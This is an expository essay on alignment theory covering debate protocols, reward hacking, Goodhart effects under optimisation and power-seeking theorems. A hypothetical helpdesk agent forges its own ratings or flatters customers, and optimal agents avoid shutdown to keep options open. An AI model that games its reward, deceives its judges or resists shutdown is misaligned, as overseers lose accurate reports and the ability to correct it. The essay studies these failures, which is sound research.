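The first three rows come from Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. The first is encouraging, but it applies only to processes described by an explicit list of states, as *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* points out. If 300 yes-or-no facts describe the state of a customer's computer, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, states, and an algorithm that takes time proportional to the number of states would never finish in practice. Real problems usually come with a short description of this kind. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* says that if the description is succinct enough, no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description.

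The third row fits the helpdesk better, since the agent sees messages and not the customer's machine. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even with unlimited time to prepare, there is most likely no way to store an optimal policy for every process of this kind so that an agent can carry it out with polynomial time and memory. Forging ratings doesn't have this difficulty, since the only obstacle is finding the key.

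*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, shows that planning for several agents can be NEXP-hard. It turns a puzzle about tiling a square board, with rules about which tiles may be neighbours, into a task for two agents who can't talk to each other. Each agent is given one position on the board and names a tile for it, and later questions reveal whether either agent misreported its position. The agents are certain to avoid penalties only if both answer from the same correct tiling of the whole board. The width of a board a billion squares across can be written in about 30 bits, so a short problem can require an enormous plan. Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE, but P is known to differ from NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every such problem.

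The NEXP result does not apply to assistance games, even though the person and the robot are also two agents with different information. This is because the best joint policy can be found by solving a single-agent, partially observed problem.

The result in the last row comes from Omid Madani and colleagues, who give a later account of it in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. No algorithm answers the question correctly for every such process, with or without discounting. Discounting does make approximation possible, because distant rewards hardly count. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, all the rewards after the first 917 steps are worth less than 0.01 in total, so a planner that ignores them can still find a policy within 0.01 of the best. Whether the best policy reaches K exactly remains undecidable.

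### What hardness implies for a definition

These worst-case results mean that no efficient method works for every process of a given kind, but a particular process may still be easy to solve. For example, we already know that the best policy for customer ratings on the original server is to forge them.

It's possible to prove something about an optimal policy without finding it. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. Exactly one of them always succeeds, so one of them must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that same strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the winning strategy must belong to the first player. Nobody knows what it is on a large board. A researcher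 might similarly prove that no optimal policy for some objective harms anyone, without being able to write down any of those policies.

Still, no general-purpose test for alignment at the optimum can be efficient unless the hard problems in the table also have efficient solutions. We can take any process from the table and add a choice at the beginning, where the agent can either take a fixed reward of K and stop, or open a door and enter the process. If people would object to its opening the door, the objective is aligned at its optimum only if no policy behind the door earns K or more. A test that always determined correctly whether the objective was aligned could therefore be used to answer the yes-or-no question about the process. No algorithm can always answer that question for processes with partial observation and an infinite horizon.

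Being unable to compute optimal policies doesn't refute the definition. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop, but "this program stops" has a clear meaning, and programmers prove it about particular programs all the time. Hubinger hoped to find a few objectives whose optimal policies people understand, and worst-case hardness doesn't rule that out. It is a problem for anyone who hopes to test whatever objective a developer proposes.

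Replacing the optimal policy with an attainable one doesn't avoid the difficulty either. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers partially observed processes that run for a fixed number of steps, and allows only policies with a short description. Finding the best such policy is complete for NP^PP, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE. This is probably easier than finding the best policy of any size, but still far from practical in the worst case. If optimal policies are a poor standard because they are hard to find, bounded optimality has much the same problem, although a real machine could run the policy if somebody found it.

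### Debate under optimal play

Debate is the clearest case of a safety proposal whose guarantee depends on optimal play. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who couldn't answer it alone decides which system won. The hope is that telling the truth is the best strategy, because the opponent will expose any lie.

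Their theoretical argument replaces the person with a polynomial-time judge. Without debaters, the judge can settle questions in P. If one system supplies evidence that the judge can check, the judge can settle questions in NP. With two debaters who both play optimally, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) states that cross-examination can extend this to NEXP.

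Suppose a customer asks whether a program will crash within 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion. One debater says that it won't, and describes the computer's memory at the halfway point and at the end. If the description of the end is false, at least one half of the run must contain a mistake. The other debater picks a half to dispute, and the first describes the memory at the middle of that half. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. An honest debater who knows the whole run can always pick a half that contains a mistake, so a debater who lies will lose.

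Hubinger objected in 2020 that nobody knows what optimal play in debate looks like when the judge is a person. The PSPACE theorem doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes a judge who checks a step of computation correctly, which removes the difference between convincing the judge and being right. People judge arbitrary text, and a false claim may be easier to defend than a true one if it offers fewer points to attack or sounds better. To show that debate is aligned at its optimum, we would have to understand superhuman play in a game of persuading people.

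Imperfect debaters are also a problem, even with a perfect judge. To describe the memory halfway through the run, the honest debater has to simulate half a trillion steps. For the hardest questions in PSPACE, the number of steps could be exponential, in which case no real system could play the honest strategy.

Beth Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal flaw that is very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

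Suppose a debater claims that RSA-2048, the 617-digit product of two unknown primes, is prime. The debater divides the possible smaller factors into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false. An honest opponent can quickly find out that the number isn't prime, using a test that doesn't reveal the factors, but doesn't know which claim is false. If the rules require the opponent to name the false claim, a guess has a 1% chance of being right.

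An optimal debater would factor the number and point to the right range, so debate passes this test under optimal play but fails it with any debater that exists. Changing the rules to let a debater say "there must be a mistake somewhere" doesn't help, because dishonest debaters could dismiss sound arguments the same way.

Later work has tried to replace unlimited debaters with limited ones. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published protocols for "doubly-efficient debate", in which the honest debater can win by simulating only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater simulates exponentially many. The protocols also work for AI systems that behave randomly.

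The protocols apply to a narrower range of questions as a result. Nayebi objects that they leave out problems that an AI system can solve efficiently but whose solution has no written justification short enough for people to check. The protocols also require the human judge to be correct and unbiased, so Hubinger's worry about persuasion remains.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed "prover-estimator debate" to address obfuscated arguments. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each is true. The prover then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%. It doesn't need to identify the false claim, and a prover that can't identify it has no good way to show that a particular estimate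 is wrong.

The honest debater can now win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, but only if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The argument about RSA-2048 isn't stable. If each of 100 claims has a probability of 99%, the probability that all are true could be anything from 0 to 99%. The honest debater would have to find a stable argument instead, and some true claims may not have one.

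### Costs that remain with unlimited computation

An ideal agent needs computation, but it also needs someone to tell it what people want. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how much communication this takes. In his model, N agents, some human and some artificial, discuss M objectives, each of which assigns every possible state a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, and they update these beliefs as they exchange messages. They succeed if every two agents' expected scores for every objective end up within ε of each other, with probability above 1 − δ.

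Nayebi proves that in the worst case any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε) bits

even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Much of the formula is intuitive. It takes about seven bits to state a number between 0 and 1 to within a hundredth, and there are M numbers to discuss.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and that developers should agree on a short list. This doesn't follow from the bound alone. If we ignore the constant factor, one person and one AI system with 100 objectives and an ε of 0.01 need about 2,700 bits, less than a page of text. With 1,000 people and one AI system, the figure is about 670 million bits, or 83 megabytes. The number of bits becomes impractical only if the number of agents or objectives is astronomically large, for instance if there are as many objectives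 as possible states of the world. Nayebi says this could happen, but doesn't show that human values involve that many objectives.

The number of states, D, is a larger obstacle. Nayebi gives a method that always brings the agents to agreement, but its first stage takes up to about MN²D messages. For the computer with 300 yes-or-no facts, D would be 2 × 10⁹⁰. He proves that a factor of D is unavoidable for one family of methods, in which no single bit changes anyone's beliefs very much and the agents first construct a shared prior in a particular way. Other methods might avoid it. Scott Aaronson showed earlier that if the agents already share a prior, the number of messages they need doesn't depend on D. Two agents then need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, or about 2,000 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

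The requirements grow much faster when the agents have limited computing power. Nayebi considers two agents who share a prior, discuss a single objective and have very loose standards of agreement. If they must be hard for an outsider to distinguish from perfect reasoners, his formula gives a number of calculations with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one protocol, however, so it doesn't rule out another that needs far fewer.

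He also proves that agents who estimate each other's beliefs by sampling can need exponentially many samples to notice a disagreement about a rare state. He concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable", which is too strong for a result about the hardest cases of one type of protocol. The administrator key example does show why rare states are a problem, because no realistic number of samples would include a conversation in which the agent guesses the key.

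Nayebi's work also bears on the exchange between Dai and Christiano. Christiano's asymptotically aligned system has perfect information about its operator, so the definition removes the need for the communication that Nayebi measures. Dai's version mentions only infinite computation, which wouldn't enable a system to determine what to value if it had no information about people.

### Can an unreachable limit guide research?

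Nayebi defends his use of idealised agents by arguing that if alignment is hard even for them, it can only be harder in practice. MIRI used a similar argument when it asked how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power.

The argument works for claims about what no agent can do. If no agent can reach agreement with fewer than a certain number of bits, real agents can't either. The argument doesn't work for claims about what the best agent would do. The best policy for customer ratings forges them, but an agent without the key won't. The best debater exposes the false claim about RSA-2048, but a real one can't. Definitions of alignment by the optimal policy depend on what the best agent would do, so a good optimal policy doesn't show that a real system is safe, nor does a bad one show that it is dangerous.

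An optimal policy that cannot be computed can still show researchers what to aim for. Christiano himself pointed out that the method behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, needed an algorithm that would play perfectly given infinite computation. Its developers still had to find a way to train a good player with a finite amount. In debate, the PSPACE theorem specified precisely what the honest debater had to do, so researchers could ask how much computation that takes and design protocols that need less.

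Nobody could have learned from optimal play alone that obfuscated arguments were a problem, since optimal debaters have no trouble with them. Barnes and Christiano discovered the problem by watching limited debaters. The difference between limited and optimal behavior matters less in Go, because a program that is still far from perfect play only loses games. An AI system that plots against people while it is weak may do harm long before it has enough computation to behave well.

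## How much the optimal policy changes when the objective is slightly wrong

Without the administrator key, the helpdesk agent's best policy is to solve problems, which scores 8.0, while flattery scores 7.8. If customers rated flattery just 0.3 higher, it would score 8.1 and become the best attainable policy. The true value of the best policy would then drop from 8 to 1.

A rise of 0.1 would not have changed the optimal policy. The optimal policy stays the same until the errors outweigh the gap between the best policy and the runner-up, and then it switches all at once. If no policy's score is wrong by more than e, a gap of more than 2e keeps the best policy in place. The gap here is 0.2, so the company can be sure of keeping the best policy only if every error is below 0.1. How often such switches happen, and how much worse the new policy is, depend on the kind of error in the objective.

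### Errors that are small everywhere

Let R be the reward that captures what people want and R̂ the proxy that the agent optimises. Suppose the two never differ by more than e, whatever the state and action. Over a whole run, they can then disagree about the value of a policy by at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ)

Let π⋆ be the optimal policy for R and π̂ the optimal policy for R̂, and write V and V̂ for the values that the two rewards give to a policy. Then

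V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − e/(1 − γ) ≥ V̂(π⋆) − e/(1 − γ) ≥ V(π⋆) − 2e/(1 − γ)

The middle step holds because no policy scores higher than π̂ on the proxy, and the other two use the limit on disagreement. The regret of π̂ is therefore at most 2e/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, and an error of e = 0.01 produces a regret of at most 2. A policy whose proxy score is within ε of the best has a regret of at most 2e/(1 − γ) + ε.

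The helpdesk example, where a change of 0.3 in the ratings lowered true value by 7 points, is consistent with this bound. The bound limits the loss as measured by a reward that the proxy closely matches, which here is the original ratings. By those ratings, switching to flattery loses only 0.2, well within the 0.6 that the bound allows for a one-step task. The loss in true value is much larger because the original ratings already overrated flattery by 6.8, and the small change was enough to make flattery the optimal policy.

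Even a valid bound can be useless if all the attainable policies have similar values. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example with three states. In helpdesk terms, the agent can be waiting (reward 0), running diagnostics (reward −1, because they slow the customer's machine) or repairing an outage (a large reward M). Only diagnostics lead to a repair, and after each repair the agent must wait for the next outage, which arrives with probability ε at each step.

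If M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. The worst policy runs diagnostics forever and earns −1 per step. But if the proxy gives diagnostics a reward of 1, because people associate them with repairs, running them forever earns 1 per step by the proxy, while the full cycle earns 21/102, or about 0.21. An error of 2 in a single state, on a reward scale from −1 to 20, therefore makes the worst policy optimal under the proxy. For average reward per step, the bound is 2e, which is 4 here. The bound holds but rules out no policy, because the best and worst policies are only 1.19 apart.

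The proxy in this example treats a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

R̂ = (1 − β)R + βV⋆

where V⋆ is the future reward that a state promises under the best policy, compared with the average, and β is above 0. They prove that for any fixed amount of conflation, however slight, the worst policy is optimal once M is large enough and ε small enough.

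This kind of error could easily arise in practice. People who choose between two short stretches of behaviour naturally consider where each one leads. The standard method for learning rewards from such choices assumes they consider only the reward already received. If each choice compares two single steps from the same state, and people choose by future value, the method learns V⋆.

### Errors that are small only on average

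Nobody can check a reward in every state, so developers usually measure its average error on a sample. A small average error doesn't guarantee a small loss. Suppose the agent meets a certain state once in a million training steps, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 there while R gives 0. If the two agree everywhere else, the average error is one millionth.

Suppose also that ordinary good work earns 0.9 per step, for a total of 90 at γ = 0.99. If the agent can reach the strange state in one step and stay there, it earns 99.9 under the proxy, so the optimal policy does this. Under R, that policy earns 0.9, about 89 less than ordinary good work, even though the average error is 10,000 times smaller than the uniform error of 0.01, which lowered the total by at most 2.

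The reason is that the value of a policy depends on where the policy goes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it as

V(π) = sum over s and a of R(s, a) F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s. The training data determine how much each error counts towards the average. Optimisation then changes the visit counts, and it favours the places where the proxy is too generous. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise warn that a reward can be accurate on the training distribution and still fail to produce good behaviour.

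A low average error does limit the regret if the data cover every combination of state and action. If each combination makes up at least a share p of the data, and the average error is a, then no single error can exceed a/p, so the regret is at most 2a/(p(1 − γ)). If p is one in a million, the average error would have to be 10⁻⁸ to bring this limit back down to 2 points. A computer described by 300 yes-or-no facts has more than 10⁹⁰ possible states, so at least one state must make up less than one part in 10⁹⁰ of the data, and no measurable error would be small enough.

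Developers run into a similar problem when they choose between reward models, networks trained to score a language model's answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that on validation tasks, reward models that reason before they grade consistently beat those that give only a verdict. This advantage shrank and often reversed when developers optimised policies against the reward models.

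### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy can also be wrong because it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that people value, such as privacy or speed, and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. People always want more of each attribute, but limited resources prevent them from having more of everything.

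They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, so it would not have finished optimising.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but the objective mentions only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose none of them can fall below zero, and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

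| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Optimum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first and ends by making things worse than they were at the start.

A second theorem shows that optimising an incomplete objective will eventually push utility down to any given level or below, however low that level is, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The objective must increase with every attribute it mentions. For every level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must also form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under some further conditions, it is enough that people care less and less about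 each extra unit of an attribute relative to the resources it uses.

The theorem holds whether the objective omits one attribute out of a thousand or nearly all of them. But it depends on the robot being free to sacrifice the omitted attributes. If the robot holds them constant, and the objective values the other attributes as people do, any gain on the objective is a gain in true utility.

People could also keep replacing the objective with one that mentions whatever they currently care about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this brings steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough. So an objective that people will soon replace may serve them well until then, even if its optimal policy is terrible.

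### Rewards that never disagree

A company might hope for a proxy that is safe to improve on at every stage of training. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

where V₁ and V₂ are the values under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, a higher proxy score can never come with a lower true value, whatever path training takes.

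"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that two rewards are almost never unhackable in a finite MDP. Over the set of all policies that choose actions based on the current state, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

Mixed policies show why the condition is so strict. Suppose the company repairs its ratings so that solving problems scores 8, refusing scores 5 and flattery scores 4, the same order as their true values of 8, 5 and 1. An agent that solves the problem for half its customers and flatters the other half averages a rating of 6 and a true value of 4.5. An agent that always refuses scores 5 on both, so it ranks below the first agent by rating but above it by true value. With the other two scores fixed, flattery must score exactly 1 to remove every such disagreement.

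Without mixtures, the repaired ratings are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues show that any finite set of policies allows useful unhackable pairs, as long as at least two of the policies differ in their visit counts. Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the strict result also holds for the set of all policies within ε of the best, for any ε above zero.

They concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", since it counts disagreements of any size, including harmless ones, such as when a proxy for washing dishes gives no credit for solving climate change. A hackable proxy can also still have a good optimal policy. The repaired ratings, for example, are highest for an agent that always solves the problem. The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt that every gain on a proxy is a real gain, but it doesn't show that most proxies have bad optimal policies.

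### When to stop optimising

Visit counts also explain why the optimal policy changes so suddenly. Karwowski and colleagues treat each policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point. In a finite MDP, these points fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in this space, and a corner furthest in that direction is an optimal policy. If the direction turns slightly, the same corner is usually still furthest, but past a certain angle a different corner is furthest and the optimal policy changes.

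We can then measure the proxy's error as the angle θ between the two rewards, after removing any part of them that doesn't affect how they rank policies. If θ is less than 90°, training that starts inside the solid at first improves both rewards. When it reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the proxy reward may then keep rising while the true reward falls.

Suppose the company knows θ but not the true reward. If training is now moving at an angle φ to the proxy, the true reward could be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the direction of movement. Further progress is safe only while this is no more than 90°, which is the same as

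cos φ ≥ sin θ

Here cos φ is how fast the proxy improves per unit of distance, as a fraction of the fastest possible rate. If θ is 30°, for example, training should stop when the rate drops below half the maximum. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the rate only falls during training, this rule picks the policy that has the best worst-case true reward of any along the path.

They tested the idea on 30,400 data points from small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated processes. Each proxy mixed the true reward with another random reward, so some were only slightly wrong and others had little to do with the true reward. In 19.3% of cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if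 the company underestimates θ.

In the other 80.7% of cases, the fully optimised policy scored at least as well on the true reward as any policy the researchers recorded during optimisation. In a small environment with nothing like the administrator key, the optimal policy for a flawed proxy is often tolerable.

### Over-optimised reward models

Language models give a more realistic test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, set the pattern for later experiments. It uses a "gold" reward model in place of people's true preferences, which are hard to measure. The researchers train a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, optimise a language model against the proxy, and evaluate the result with the gold model.

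They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy π₀ to the new policy π, which is the average of

log(π(a | s)/π₀(a | s))

over what the new policy does. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks and then falls, and it disappears entirely at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

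Larger language models gained less from optimisation but over-optimised about as much as smaller ones. Adding a KL penalty to the training objective did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported, with GPT-4 as the judge, that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

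The obvious remedy is a more accurate proxy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much that helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, while their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and used the proxy to choose the best. They then recorded the highest average gold score that the chosen responses reached at any number of samples.

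With the smallest proxy and noiseless data, the peak gain grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or to its square root, though growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well. Their theoretical model gives an upper limit on the gain of

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the probability that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra optimisation cannot raise this limit. If p is 1, doubling the limit that 600 comparisons set would take about a trillion comparisons. Making a proxy somewhat less wrong therefore buys only a little more room to optimise.

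*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports two other experiments that show how large the losses can be. The models were trained against rubrics, which are checklists for grading an answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

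*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports testing a legal reasoning model on 320 held-out examples before and after training. The model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4, so its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 examples, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, when the KL divergence was still only about 0.007. This is a single small study, but it suggests that a policy can get much worse while its KL divergence is still small.

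An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It ranks answers exactly as the true reward does, so using it to choose the best of many answers does no harm. Other errors can make the true reward fall from the beginning, or fall and then recover.

In a less trivial case from Aouad and colleagues' proof, the proxy scores each response at its expected true reward, given all the comparisons. Any policy based on the same data then earns, on average, a true reward equal to its proxy score, so optimising the proxy harder can't lower the expected true reward. A response that nobody has compared gets an average score, so optimisation doesn't particularly favour it. But calculating these scores requires correct beliefs, before seeing any data, about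 how rewards are distributed, and nobody has those for a real language model.

### Rare errors of enormous size

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that the optimal policy stays close to the original one. Whether this is enough depends on how often the proxy makes extremely large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as

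U = V + X

where V is true utility and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose that under the original policy the error X exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. A new policy could produce errors above a million with probability 10⁻⁵ and otherwise behave as before. These errors alone add at least 10 points to the average proxy score, while the KL divergence from the original policy is about 10⁻⁵ × log(10⁷), or 0.00016. If the new policy instead produces errors above a billion with probability 10⁻⁸, they still add at least 10 points, and the divergence falls to about 0.0000002.

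Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policy achieves an average score as high as we like while its KL divergence from the original policy is as close to zero as we like. If true utility is light-tailed, such a policy is worth no more in the limit than the original. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means only that optimisation achieves nothing useful.

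The choice of penalty also matters. In this example, the χ² divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues penalise would stay near 100, however rare and extreme the errors became. If the tails were even heavier, the divergence would also shrink towards zero.

The result is the opposite if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit. The optimal policy then achieves as much true utility as we like, provided the penalty is weak enough. An imperfect objective can therefore have an excellent optimal policy even when its errors have no upper limit.

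Kwa and colleagues found that the score distributions of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for word sequences that one of the models overrated. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have required 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is somewhat reassuring, but they expect that error and utility are not independent in practice, and future rewards could have heavier tails. Developers can rule out this failure by capping the reward. The helpdesk's ratings already stop at 10, but that doesn't prevent an agent with the key from forging them.

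### Exposing a flaw or condemning everything

Defenders of optimal-policy definitions can treat this sensitivity as an advantage. The state that appeared once in a million training steps contributed almost nothing to the average error, but the optimal policy went straight to it. Asking what the optimal policy would do is therefore a good way to find errors that a sample would miss. This fits Hubinger's argument from Goodhart's law.

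Critics can reply that a test is of little use for choosing between objectives if nearly all of them fail it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), also by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, lends support to this view. It considers an agent that knows how the world works and chooses the optimal policy for a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, almost any such objective leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies impractically many bits of information about what people want.

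They define a catastrophe by comparing an agent's performance with that of two others. The first knows nothing about the world, so it is useless but mostly harmless. For instance, a coding agent that makes random changes to an energy grid's software would struggle to get any of them accepted. The second is highly competent but pursues an arbitrary objective. It does far worse, because it may rearrange the world into something people can't live in. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between those two levels.

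If the paper is right, ratings fail the test both alone and when combined with an expert review of every hundredth conversation, but the company would still like to know which to use. According to the same paper, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and produce valuable results. A better objective might allow a looser limit, but the company can't learn this from a test that both objectives fail.

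Recording how much true value the optimal policy loses, instead of whether it passes, solves part of the problem. Suppose the agent can't tamper with its ratings, and one objective scores flattery highest while another scores refusing hard cases highest. Neither objective selects the best policy, but the first loses 7 points of true value and the second loses 3. If the agent can tamper with its ratings, both objectives may lead it to forge them, and the loss would then be the same for both.

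The test can still separate broad types of objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* applies its argument to objectives that score outcomes, and contrasts these with objectives that score actions directly, as in training a system to imitate people. Hubinger's favoured example, imitative amplification, is of the second type. A company may have to score outcomes because it wants an agent to do something no person knows how to do. Comparing how far it can optimise each objective before true value begins to fall is then more useful than applying the test.

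## Whether trained systems come to resemble optimal policies

Suppose the helpdesk company doubles its computing budget every year and keeps training its agents on customer ratings. The optimal policy for maximizing those ratings is to forge them. The company can infer something about its future agents from this only if more training and capability bring them closer to that policy.

Hubinger's argument from Goodhart's law assumes that trained systems come to resemble optimal policies. He would expect better agents to find more of the ways to raise their ratings, including the bad ones. Anyone who judges objectives by attainable policies would expect agents to stay near the best policy they can reach, and to change abruptly when they can reach a better one. Shah's approach doesn't require predicting whether systems will come to resemble optimal policies, because developers check what each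 system does. Turner expects agents to pursue whatever earned them reward during training, so a more capable agent might only get better at that, even where it no longer brings good ratings.

When a trained system does something nobody wanted, it may be pursuing its base objective, some other objective, or no particular objective. Only the first case would show that the system is coming to resemble the optimal policy for the base objective.

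### What most optimal policies have in common

Before Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target, he proved well-known theorems about optimal policies. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what these policies usually do if we don't know which reward they are optimal for.

Suppose the helpdesk agent can either let the company switch it off for good or stay on. If it stays on, it can settle permanently into serving home customers or business customers. Each of the three outcomes brings a fixed reward at every step from then on, and the agent's only objective is to maximize its average reward. Any three different rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. If the agent could settle into any of 999 outcomes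 by staying on, being switched off would be optimal in only one assignment in 1,000.

The general proof also works by swapping rewards. Suppose the options available after one action include a copy of all those available after another. Swapping the rewards of matching states then turns any reward function that favours the action with fewer options into one that favours the action with more. "Most reward functions" therefore means that at least as many rearrangements of any given reward function favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

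Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V⋆(s) − R(s) ]

Here V⋆(s) is the value of the best policy from state s, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three outcomes, its power is 3/4.

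Seeking power is usually, but not always, optimal in these results. In one example, the action with a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and the action with a power of 2/3 is optimal for the rest. The higher-power action keeps an extra option open, but it delays an agent that doesn't need that option.

It is harder to say what the theorems imply about a reward that somebody chose, as the company did, than about one drawn at random. If the agent's return is the rating for one conversation, being switched off overnight doesn't lower that return, whatever most rewards would favour. One commenter pointed out that a room with a few extra atoms has vastly more possible states than the same room without them, yet nobody expects an agent to prefer the fuller room for that reason. Turner and colleagues recognise that designers try to specify good rewards, but think it may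 be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues also cautioned that trained policies are rarely optimal. They still expected their main conclusions to hold, because reinforcement learning is meant to bring policies closer to the optimum.

Richard Ngo thought this was a mistake. Convergence proofs like the one for value iteration mostly concern algorithms that keep a separate entry for every state, which nobody uses for hard problems. The optimal policy would also be impossibly complex in anything like the real world. Ngo compared it to a cheat sheet, which gives the same answers as a skilled person in very simple cases but is a different kind of thing. He knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game *StarCraft*, but he could still say that AlphaStar, a system that plays it well, wouldn't take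 over the world.

Turner replied that optimal policies help to predict what a very capable agent won't do. He couldn't foresee how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was sure that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that avoiding shutdown makes most goals easier to achieve, a much more intelligent agent will see it too. This reply doesn't require the agent to be optimal, but it does assume that the agent has a goal of the kind the theorems describe. Ngo doubted that too, because the goals a network learns may be very different from the reward functions that people could write down.

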